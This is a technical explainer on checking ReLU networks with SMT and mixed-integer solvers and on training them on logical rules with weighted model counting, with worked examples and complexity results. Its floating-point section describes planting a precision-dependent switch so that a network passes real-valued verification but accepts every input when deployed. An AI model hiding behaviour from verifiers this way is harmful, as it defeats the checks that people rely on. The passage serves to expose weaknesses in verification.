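# Verifying the sensitivity of neural networks with SMT solvers and training them on logical constraints with weighted model counting

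## Networks, logical formulas and the two questions asked of them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer sets using examples. People can't check the trained function by reading it, because nobody writes down the rule it follows. Formal logic can help both after and during training. After training, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic, can search for an input on which the network breaks a stated property, or prove that no such input exists. During training, weighted model counting (WMC) turns a rule about the outputs into a probability, which the training procedure then increases. *Symbolic Logic meets Machine Learning* (Belle, 2020) discusses both uses as routes to correct systems, but they answer different questions that are easy to confuse.

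### The network and its training

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result. The activation that suits logic best is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $\max(0, z)$: a positive number passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. With the weights of layer $i$ in a matrix $W_i$ and its biases in a vector $B_i$, the layer computes

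$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i).$$

A network whose hidden units all work this way is a ReLU network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use a tiny one as their running example. It has one input $x$ and two hidden units, and its output always equals $x$. The hidden units can be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with the output being the first minus the second. If the output adds them instead, the network computes the absolute value $|x|$, which has two linear pieces that meet at zero, where one unit switches off and the other switches on. Larger ReLU networks have far more pieces, but every piece is still linear.

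A classifier has one output per class, and its prediction is the class with the largest output. A last step often rescales the outputs so that they can serve as probabilities. Softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a single yes-or-no output $z$ into a number between 0 and 1.

Training starts from random weights and a loss function, which measures how bad the network's predictions are on labelled examples. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a little way against it:

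$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a "network" with a single weight $w = 1$ that predicts $wx$, and one example with $x = 2$ and correct answer 6. The squared error is $(2-6)^2 = 16$ and its gradient is $-16$. With $\eta = 0.1$ the weight moves to 2.6, the prediction to 5.2, and the error drops to 0.64. Real training repeats this over random batches of examples. When it stops, the weights stop changing, and what remains is an ordinary fixed function.

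Gradient descent works only if the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that the number of wrong predictions does not, so people minimise a smooth substitute such as squared error. A logical rule has the same problem, because it is either true or false and a small change to a weight usually does not change which.

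### Formulas, satisfying assignments and solvers

A propositional formula combines true/false variables with "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$) and "not" ($\neg$). An assignment that makes the formula true is called a model, which is unrelated to a machine-learning model. For example, $(A \lor B) \land (\neg A \lor C)$ has a model with A true, B false and C true, while $(A \lor B) \land \neg A \land \neg B$ has no model. The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a formula has at least one model. Solvers report SAT if it does and UNSAT if it doesn't.

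SMT extends the task to formulas whose basic statements belong to some theory. For ReLU networks the theory is linear real arithmetic, where the statements are inequalities in which real-valued variables are only multiplied by constants and added together. The formula $x - y > 0 \,\land\, x \geq 0$ is satisfiable, for instance with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. The formula $x \leq 0 \,\land\, x \geq 10$ is unsatisfiable, but a plain SAT solver that treated its two halves as unrelated true/false variables would report it as satisfiable.

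The formulas are restricted to linear real arithmetic because satisfiability is harder to decide in richer theories. In linear real arithmetic the problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, but Albarghouthi notes that solvers can handle large formulas in practice. With polynomials, the best known algorithms are doubly exponential, and with functions such as the cosine, no algorithm can decide every case. A ReLU can be encoded exactly in linear arithmetic because it is two linear cases joined by an "or". The sigmoid contains an exponential, so an encoding in linear arithmetic has to approximate it.

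A solver that only looks for satisfying assignments can also prove theorems by refutation, as Belle describes in *Logic meets Learning*. A conclusion follows from a set of premises exactly when no assignment satisfies both the premises and the negation of the conclusion.

### Does any input break the property?

Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly, so nobody can prove that a network does it. Albarghouthi proposes verifying partial properties instead, each made up of a condition on the inputs and a claim about the outputs. Katz and colleagues checked one such property for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower. The system chooses the option with the lowest score. Another common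 property is local robustness, which holds when every input within a given distance of one chosen input receives the same class as that input.

Let $f$ be the network, $X$ the set of admissible inputs and $\psi$ the claim about the network's output. Verification means determining whether $\psi(f(x))$ holds for *every* $x$ in $X$. To do this, the solver searches for an $x$ in $X$ for which $\psi(f(x))$ fails, using a formula that encodes the network as a set of constraints. UNSAT means that no such input exists and the claim holds, while SAT comes with a specific input as a counterexample. In a toy example from Albarghouthi, the function is $f(x) = x$, the inputs lie within 0.1 of 1, and the claim is that the output is at least 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample.

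A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. The absolute-value network shows how a verifier can be sound but incomplete. Suppose $x$ ranges from $-1$ to 1 and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1.5, which is true because $|x|$ never exceeds 1. A fast checker that bounds each unit separately finds that each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim. The checker is sound because it has proved nothing false, but it is incomplete because it can't settle the query. A complete verifier also uses the fact that the two hidden units are never positive at the same time.

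Authors use these terms differently. Katz and colleagues call a procedure sound only if both its SAT and UNSAT answers are correct, and Albarghouthi applies both terms to the encoding of a network as well as to the verdict. Even an algorithm that is sound on paper can be implemented incorrectly. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system that contains a verified network, warns that SMT solvers generally come without a proof of their own soundness, so a bug in one could invalidate the result. The usual encodings also use exact real numbers, while the deployed network runs in rounded machine arithmetic. Albarghouthi cites work in which networks verified over the reals were not robust at the level of bits.

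### How much probability do rule-obeying outputs get?

During training, the input is a known training example, and the uncertainty is in the outputs. Suppose that for one photograph a network assigns probability 0.5 to A, "there is a cat", and 0.2 to B, "there is a dog". Every photograph in the collection shows at least one of these animals, so the rule is $A \lor B$. How much of the network's probability goes to outputs that satisfy this rule?

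Weighted model counting gives the answer. A literal is a variable or its negation, and each literal $\ell$ carries a weight $w(\ell)$; here the weight of A is 0.5, that of $\neg A$ is also 0.5, and B and $\neg B$ weigh 0.2 and 0.8. The weight of a complete assignment is the product of the weights of its literals. The weighted model count of a formula $\varphi$ is the sum over its models:

$$\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi; w) = \sum_{I \models \varphi} \; \prod_{\ell \in I} w(\ell).$$

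| A | B | Weight of the assignment | Obeys "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | yes |
| true | false | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | yes |
| false | true | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | yes |
| false | false | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | no |

The probabilities of the three rows that obey the rule add up to 0.6, which is the formula's weighted model count (WMC). For the same formula, the answer to SAT is yes and the answer to plain model counting (#SAT) is 3. Unlike the rule's truth value, the weighted count changes smoothly with the network's probabilities, as gradient descent requires. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) proposes the negative logarithm of the weighted count as a training penalty.

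WMC sums over whole assignments because multiplying the probabilities of a formula's parts can give the wrong answer when the parts share a variable. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) gives the example $(a \lor b) \land (\neg b \lor c)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are true with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. The bracket $a \lor b$ holds with probability 0.55 and the bracket $\neg b \lor c$ with probability 0.925, so their product is about 0.509. The correct count, over four models, is 0.475. The product is too high because making $b$ true satisfies the first bracket but makes the second harder to satisfy. Summing over assignments can take a lot of computation, since $n$ variables have $2^n$ assignments. WMC is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and algorithms can avoid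 the full enumeration only for some formulas.

The definition multiplies literal weights, which treats the variables as independent given the input, so 0.6 is the probability under that assumption. It also allows only true/false variables. Weighted model integration, which Belle describes as the extension to real-valued variables, replaces part of the sum with integrals.

In verification, the solver searches for an input while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas training with WMC adjusts the weights on fixed inputs. A count of 0.999 on every training example does not determine what the network does on inputs outside the training set.

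### Why testing settles neither question

Testing runs the network on a sample of inputs and records how often it goes wrong. Any failure is a valid counterexample, but passing tests cover only the points tested. If the inputs that break a property make up one millionth of the admissible region, then 100,000 tests drawn uniformly at random from that region will all pass with a probability of about 90 per cent. An attacker does not draw inputs at random and can search for the ones that fail. Exhaustive testing is infeasible because even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and allowing each pixel just two values already gives about $10^{236}$ images.

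A pass-or-fail check is a problem for training partly because it discards the weighted model count. If we round the cat-and-dog network's outputs to true or false, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.2 pass the rule just as 0.99 and 0.2 do, although the weighted counts are 0.608 and 0.992 respectively.

One could instead draw random true/false assignments from the network's own probabilities and use the share that obeys the rule as an unbiased estimate of the weighted count. But Maene and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy is inversely proportional to the count. If a rule over 30 variables has a single model and every network output is still at 0.5, the count is $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. Almost every sample then breaks the rule, and the samples don't show which way to move the weights. Sampling gets easier as the network becomes confident,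 so it is least useful at the start of training, when guidance is most needed.

### Where the two lines of work came from

Weighted model counting grew out of probabilistic inference. A Bayesian network, which is unrelated to a neural network, describes a set of uncertain variables with a graph and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. *On Probabilistic Inference by Weighted Model Counting* (Chavira and Darwiche, 2008) describes how to translate such a network into a weighted propositional formula. Each model of the formula corresponds to one complete state of the variables, and its weight equals that state's probability. The paper's small example has three variables and twelve states. To find the probability of an observation that fixes two of the variables, one sets the weight of every contradicting state to zero and adds up the rest. Two states remain, with weights 0.002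 and 0.018, so the probability is 0.02. The method was attractive for its speed, since it could draw on decades of engineering in SAT solvers. *Performing Bayesian Inference by Weighted Model Counting* had already taken up this idea, after work showing that SAT algorithms extend efficiently to counting. Training with WMC uses the same counting but takes the weights from a neural network's outputs instead of probability tables.

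Verification comes from the study of ordinary programs. Albarghouthi traces it to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved a factorial routine correct by proving a small lemma for each instruction and joining the lemmas together. SMT solvers later automated much of this kind of reasoning. A neural network is also a program, with an unusually simple structure and an unusually large number of constants. To Albarghouthi's knowledge, Pulina and Tacchella were the first to encode a neural network as constraints for verification, in 2010. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes how they passed the constraints to an off-the-shelf SMT solver. In 2017, Katz and colleagues put the limit of earlier dedicated tools at roughly a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, and reported results for collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

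## Writing a trained network as a formula

An SMT solver works on formulas, so checking a trained network requires translating it into a formula first. For ReLU networks, this translation is mechanical and exact, and the formula is about as long as the list of the network's weights.

### One constraint per unit

Each input gets a real-valued variable, and each hidden unit gets two: $z$ for its weighted sum and $h$ for its output. The weighted sum becomes an equation, which is linear because the trained weights are fixed numbers. The ReLU becomes a choice between two linear cases:

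$$(z \geq 0 \,\land\, h = z) \;\lor\; (z \leq 0 \,\land\, h = 0).$$

Both cases allow $z = 0$, which is harmless because both give $h = 0$. Katz and colleagues wrote the same constraint in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, as an if-then-else expression in which $h$ equals $z$ if $z \geq 0$, and 0 otherwise.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and it computes

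$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5.$$

The network accepts an input if $y$ is above 0 and rejects it otherwise. As a formula, it is the conjunction of these lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
& 0 \leq x_1 \leq 1, \quad 0 \leq x_2 \leq 1 \\
& z_1 = x_1 - x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1 \\
& (z_1 \geq 0 \land h_1 = z_1) \lor (z_1 \leq 0 \land h_1 = 0) \\
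& (z_2 \geq 0 \land h_2 = z_2) \lor (z_2 \leq 0 \land h_2 = 0) \\
& y = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

The inputs determine the values of all the other variables. At $(0.9, 0.5)$ both weighted sums are 0.4, so $h_1 = h_2 = 0.4$ and $y = 0.3$, and the network accepts. So far the formula is only an indirect way to run the network, since every input gives a satisfying assignment.

### The input region and the negated property

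Now suppose we want to know whether the network is locally robust at $(0.9, 0.5)$, meaning that it also accepts every input in which neither coordinate has moved by more than some radius $r$. We add the region to the formula:

$$0.9 - r \leq x_1 \leq 0.9 + r, \quad 0.5 - r \leq x_2 \leq 0.5 + r.$$

The claim is that $y > 0$ throughout this region. We add its negation, $y \leq 0$, so that UNSAT means the claim holds. If we added the claim itself, the solver would return SAT as soon as it found one accepted input, such as $(0.9, 0.5)$, which would not prove the claim for the other inputs.

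With $r = 0.1$, $x_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible value of $z_1$ is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, and the smallest possible value of $z_2$ is $0.8 + 0.4 - 1 = 0.2$. Both units therefore stay active, and the output simplifies to

$$y = (x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.5 = 2x_1 - 1.5.$$

Since $x_1$ is at least 0.8, $y$ is at least 0.1. This contradicts $y \leq 0$, so the query is unsatisfiable and the network is robust at this radius.

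With $r = 0.2$, $x_1$ can fall to 0.7. The input $(0.7, 0.5)$ gives $y = -0.1$, so the query is satisfiable and the solver returns a counterexample. The critical radius is 0.15, where $x_1$ can fall to 0.75 and $y$ to 0. Because an output of 0 means "reject", the network is robust for every radius below 0.15 but not at 0.15.

For a classifier with more than two classes, negating the claim turns "and" into "or". If the claim is that class 3 scores higher than each of nine other classes, its negation is that at least one of the nine scores at least as high as class 3. One can put this disjunction into a single formula or run nine separate queries, all of which must return UNSAT to prove the claim.

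The arithmetic above was easy because neither hidden unit switched between active and inactive within the region. A choice of which units are active is called an activation pattern. Each pattern has its own region of the input space and its own linear function. The example network has four patterns, and their regions are the four triangles formed when the lines $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ cut the unit square.

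| Active units | Where in the square | Output $y$ | Accepts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | $x_1 \geq x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1$ | $2x_1 - 1.5$ | $x_1 > 0.75$ |
| only the first | $x_1 \geq x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 < 1$ | $x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$ | $x_1 - x_2 > 0.5$ |
| only the second | $x_1 < x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ | $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$ |
| neither | $x_1 < x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 < 1$ | $-0.5$ | never |

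In *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, Gokavarapu (2025) proves the general result that the graph of a ReLU network is a finite union of flat-sided pieces, one for each activation pattern that some input can produce. Neighbouring pieces meet where some weighted sum is zero. A network with $N$ ReLUs has up to $2^N$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues observed that ordinary SMT solvers face this exponential growth when they receive the ReLUs as plain disjunctions, so practical solvers need better ways to search.

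### The mixed-integer form

Many verifiers replace the disjunction with a switch variable $\delta$ that can only be 0 or 1. This makes the formula a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The form requires a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the weighted sum $z$, with $l < 0 < u$:

$$h \geq 0, \quad h \geq z, \quad h \leq u\,\delta, \quad h \leq z - l(1 - \delta).$$

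In the example network, $z_1$ always lies between $-1$ and 1. When $\delta = 1$, the last two inequalities become $h \leq 1$ and $h \leq z$. Together with $h \geq z$ and $h \geq 0$, they give $h = z$ and $z \geq 0$, the active case. When $\delta = 0$, they become $h \leq 0$ and $h \leq z + 1$. Combined with the same two constraints, they give $h = 0$ and $z \leq 0$, the inactive case. Gokavarapu proves that if the bounds are valid, the SMT version of a network is satisfiable exactly when the MILP version is.

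People call this the big-M form because it often uses one huge constant $M$ in place of computed bounds. Katz and colleagues used such a constant when they compared their solver with MILP software. Bounds that are too narrow exclude some of the network's real behaviour. With $u = 0.3$ for $z_1$, the input $(0.9, 0.5)$ would require both $h_1 \geq 0.4$ and $h_1 \leq 0.3$. The formula would then exclude that input, and an UNSAT answer would prove nothing about it.

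Bounds that are too wide are correct, but they loosen the relaxation that MILP solvers usually start from. This relaxation lets $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, which replaces the two-piece ReLU with the triangle that encloses it. The top edge of the triangle gives the constraint $h \leq u(z - l)/(u - l)$. At $z = 0$, where the true output is 0, bounds of $-1$ and 1 allow $h$ to reach 0.5, while bounds of $-1000$ and 1000 allow 500. Wide bounds can also cause numerical errors, because solvers accept a $\delta$ that is within a small tolerance of a whole number. If $M$ is one million, a $\delta$ of one millionth lets an "inactive" unit output 1.

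The disjunction needs no bounds. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the MILP form is guaranteed to have suitable bounds only if the query limits every input.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

A cleverer encoding would almost certainly not make verification easy for every network. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete when the conditions on inputs and outputs are conjunctions of linear inequalities. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would also give one for every other problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the published proof and repaired them, so the claim is correct.

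The first half of the proof must show that the problem is in NP. The original argument works by guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. But the guess is a list of real numbers, and the argument doesn't rule out that every counterexample needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, only linear inequalities remain, and linear programming solves those in polynomial time. By a standard theorem about linear programs, a counterexample of manageable length exists whenever any counterexample does, which the original argument had not shown. The same approach gives a fast algorithm for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, however many linear units they have.

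The second half has to show that verification is at least as hard as some problem already known to be NP-complete. The usual choice is 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas made of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins three literals by "or". Take

$$(a \lor b \lor c) \land (\neg a \lor \neg b \lor c).$$

We build a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and one ReLU per clause. Following the layout in Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, each ReLU outputs 1 when its clause fails:

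$$v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c), \quad v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c - 1).$$

The second expression comes from $1 - (1-a) - (1-b) - c$, where $1 - a$ stands for "not $a$". If $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ is 0, the second clause fails and $v_2 = 1$. The output $y_1 = 1 - v_1 - v_2$ equals 1 exactly when both clauses hold.

This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network also accepts every number in between. Setting all three inputs to 0.5 makes both weighted sums $-0.5$, so $v_1 = v_2 = 0$ and $y_1 = 1$. Unless fractions are ruled out, every 3-SAT formula would appear satisfiable in the same way, because three literals worth 0.5 each always add up to more than 1.

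Katz and colleagues tried to rule them out with an extra part of the network, a gadget. For a small constant $\varepsilon$ it requires

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \varepsilon) \leq \varepsilon,$$

which they believed to hold only when $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. But with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $x = 0.5$, both ReLUs output 0 and the condition holds. Sälzer and Lange note that for any $\varepsilon$ up to one half, every $x$ between 0 and 1 passes. Manino and colleagues likewise found the condition useless, and replace it with

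$$x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) = 0.$$

For $x$ up to 0.5, the ReLU outputs 0 and the left side is $x$, which is zero only at $x = 0$. For larger $x$, the left side is $x - (2x - 1) = 1 - x$, which is zero only at $x = 1$. The left side is never negative between 0 and 1, so the network can add up the left sides for all inputs in a second output $y_2$. Requiring $y_2 = 0$ then forces every input to be 0 or 1. The earlier repair by Sälzer and Lange requires $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) = \tfrac12$, so $x$ must lie exactly half a unit from 0.5.

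The query is now whether any input with every coordinate between 0 and 1 gives $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$. For the formula above, the input $a = 1$, $b = c = 0$ does. A verifier that could answer such queries quickly for every network could also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

Sälzer and Lange show that the hardness does not depend on the unusual shape of the networks in this construction. The problem is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. These results describe the worst case. A satisfiable query always has a counterexample short enough to check by running the network, but no known form of proof is short for every unsatisfiable query.

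### Fixed-point numbers and single bits

Deployed networks work with rounded numbers. Many small devices use fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of some small step. Engineers call the conversion quantization. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example of what it can do to a proof. Their network computes

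$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 4x_2),$$

and its output must be at least 2.7. At $(0.749, 0.498)$ the exact output is 2.745, which is fine. With six bits after the binary point, the step is 1/64. Rounding the inputs down to multiples of 1/64 gives 0.734375 and 0.484375, and the output drops to 2.6875, which violates the property. Sena and colleagues print 2.6867, which is not a multiple of 1/64 but leads to the same verdict.

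The accept-or-reject network has the same weakness near its critical radius. Over the reals it is robust at radius 0.14, because $x_1$ is then at least 0.76 and $y$ at least 0.02. But a device that rounds inputs down to multiples of 1/8 turns 0.76 into 0.75, computes $y = 0$ and rejects.

An exact formula for a quantized network has to include the rounding. In Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, each unit computes a weighted sum of whole numbers, drops the lowest $k$ bits, and clips the result to the range from 0 to $2^N - 1$. The formula uses the theory of bit-vectors, whose variables are strings of bits of fixed length, and the solver analyzes the circuits that add and multiply them. Rounding turns the activation function from two straight lines into a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. Solvers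 for real-valued networks rely mainly on linear programming, which is of little use on a staircase. Henzinger and his co-authors make the formulas smaller by working out in advance which values can't change and giving each variable only as many bits as it needs. Together with a third technique that removes redundant constraints, this made their solver up to a thousand times faster.

They also prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the property is written in a logic of bitwise operations on the outputs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. The proof translates formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "for every $a$ there is a $b$ such that…", into verification queries. With $k$ variables under "for every", it uses numbers $2^k$ bits long, so that one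 number can record a truth value for every combination of those variables' values. The query stays short because it only has to include this length, which takes about $k$ binary digits to write. The theorem therefore applies when word lengths can grow. If every number has 8 bits, one can guess an input and check it by running the network, so the problem is in NP. The result gives a reason to expect bit-exact verification to be hard, but it does not by itself explain why an 8-bit network is slow to verify.

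At the extreme of quantization, arithmetic disappears from the formula. In a binarized network nearly all weights and all activations are $-1$ or 1, and each unit outputs the sign of a rescaled weighted sum. Take a unit with weights 1, $-1$ and 1 that outputs 1 when its weighted sum is at least 0. Each input that matches the sign of its weight adds 1 to the sum and each mismatch subtracts 1, so the unit outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the three inputs match. Writing $p_i$ for "input $i$ is 1", the condition is

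$$(p_1 \land \neg p_2) \lor (p_1 \land p_3) \lor (\neg p_2 \land p_3).$$

This is an ordinary propositional formula, so a SAT solver can handle it without any theory of arithmetic. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, were, to their knowledge, the first to verify a deep network through an exact Boolean encoding. They tested a network with five fully connected layers that classified handwritten digits. For up to 95 per cent of the images they considered, they either found an adversarial change or proved that none existed. An exact Boolean formula also lets us count the inputs that break a property. However, Henzinger and colleagues remark that few people deploy binarized networks.

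### Floating point and the program that actually runs

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of its terms. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In 64-bit arithmetic that rounds down, working from left to right gives 0, because $2^{53} + 1$ needs one more digit than the format keeps and loses the 1. Reordering the sum as $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The result can also depend on the precision, since $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

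A real-valued formula treats all these sums as equal to 1, so anyone who can edit the network can hide a switch in it. Suppose an attacker changes the output of the accept-or-reject network to

$$y' = y + 1 - (2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}).$$

Over the reals, $y'$ equals $y$, so every proof about the old network also holds for the new one. In 32-bit arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, the bracket is 0 and $y' = y + 1$. Since $y$ is never below $-0.5$, the deployed program accepts every input, including those a solver has proved it rejects. Szász and colleagues built networks on this principle, with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or the order of operations rather than on the input. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' behaviour. Running the verifier with perfect precision would not help, because it would still describe a different function from the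 one the program computes.

These networks were designed to deceive, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a network trained without that aim loses its guarantee. Manino and colleagues provide a little evidence on that. They translated queries from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, into C programs and re-ran the counterexamples that the verifiers had found. For 206 of 208 unsafe properties, at least one counterexample still worked. They had no such check for the "safe" verdicts and had to rely on the verifiers' results.

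A proof with a margin is more robust to rounding errors. At radius 0.1, the accept-or-reject network has $y \geq 0.1$, while the rounding errors of a straightforward 32-bit implementation are around one ten-millionth, too small to change the verdict. Using this argument in general requires a bound on the rounding error that holds for every order in which the hardware might add the terms, and on parallel hardware the order can change from run to run. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound under those conditions. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to avoid the problem, because its rounding error has a known limit.

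The direct alternative is to verify the network's program instead of its mathematical function. Sena and colleagues write the input region as an "assume" statement before the network's code and the property as an "assert" statement after it. A software verifier then translates the whole program into a formula that includes every rounding step, which catches errors that a formula over the reals would miss. For example, the activation function SoftSign, $x/(1 + |x|)$, never decreases over the reals, but Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.00000286.

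To test how well such tools handle neural networks, they assembled 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight verifiers on each for up to 15 minutes. They knew most of the correct answers in advance, either from how they had built the program or from trying every possible 32-bit input. About half the programs were safe.

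| Verifier | Correct verdicts | Safe programs called unsafe | Unsafe programs called safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a verifier solved 11 per cent of the programs correctly, got 3 per cent wrong and gave no verdict on the rest. PeSCo's ten errors were the most dangerous kind, because it certified programs that had a fault. Some of the false alarms occurred because the tools had no exact definition of mathematical functions such as the exponential. When the researchers supplied C code for these functions, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes on the 180 programs that used them, but most of the new verdicts from CPAChecker and PeSCo were wrong.

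Size was the larger obstacle. The average verifier solved 42 per cent of the programs that contained a single layer, and fewer than 10 per cent in every category of complete networks. One category consisted of 3-SAT-style formulas turned into networks with the gadget described above. ESBMC solved all the networks built from formulas with 5 variables, only four of those with 8, and none of the larger ones. A formula with 8 variables has just 256 assignments, but the verifier receives only the floating-point program and has to search far more inputs.

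The tools have not improved steadily since. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the 912 programs but made ten errors, while the 2026 version solved 114 and made none. Everyone who wrote the study helps to develop ESBMC, but they ran it with its competition settings and did not change it for the test. For now, bit-exact verification of floating-point code works for single layers and very small networks, and guarantees for larger networks rely on real-valued formulas.

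## How a solver decides the formula

Solving one linear program for each activation pattern would decide any network formula, but most networks have far too many patterns, so a practical solver has to rule out large groups of them together. The accept-or-reject network is small enough to show how. The claim this time is that it never accepts an input whose $x_1$ is at most 0.5, so the solver receives the network's constraints along with

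$$0 \leq x_1 \leq 0.5, \quad 0 \leq x_2 \leq 1, \quad y > 0.$$

Trying every pattern would take four linear programs. A solver that combines guesses with bounds gets by with two branches.

### Guessing phases and learning from conflicts

Most SMT solvers use a procedure called DPLL(T). It extends DPLL, a 1961 search method for propositional formulas named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The T stands for "theory", which here is linear arithmetic. A propositional part of the solver handles one true/false variable per ReLU, where "true" means active. A separate theory solver handles the linear inequalities that follow from those choices. The two work in a loop:

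1. Pick a ReLU without a phase and guess one.
2. Work out what the clauses now force. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the last one must be true.
3. Pass the resulting inequalities to the theory solver.
4. If they contradict each other, work out which guesses are to blame, add a clause that forbids this combination, and go back to an earlier point in the search.

The loop ends with SAT when every ReLU has a phase and the inequalities still have a solution. It ends with UNSAT when the solver reaches a contradiction and has no guess left to undo.

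On the example query, both weighted sums range from $-1$ to 0.5, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each at most 0.5. These bounds give only $y \leq 0.5$, which doesn't rule out an accepted input, so the solver has to guess.

| Phases so far | What follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| none | $y \leq 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$ | undecided, so guess that $h_2$ is inactive |
| $h_2$ inactive (guessed) | $y = h_1 - 0.5 \leq 0$ | contradicts $y > 0$, so learn that $h_2$ is active |
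| $h_2$ active (learned) | $x_2 \geq 1 - x_1 \geq 0.5$, so $z_1 \leq 0$ and $h_1$ is inactive; then $y = h_2 - 0.5 \leq 0$ | contradicts $y > 0$ with no guess left: UNSAT |

The solver never had to decide the phase of $h_1$. In the first branch the phase didn't matter, and in the second the theory solver derived it from the inequalities, which is called theory propagation. The claim holds with no margin, since the inputs $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ both give $y = 0$.

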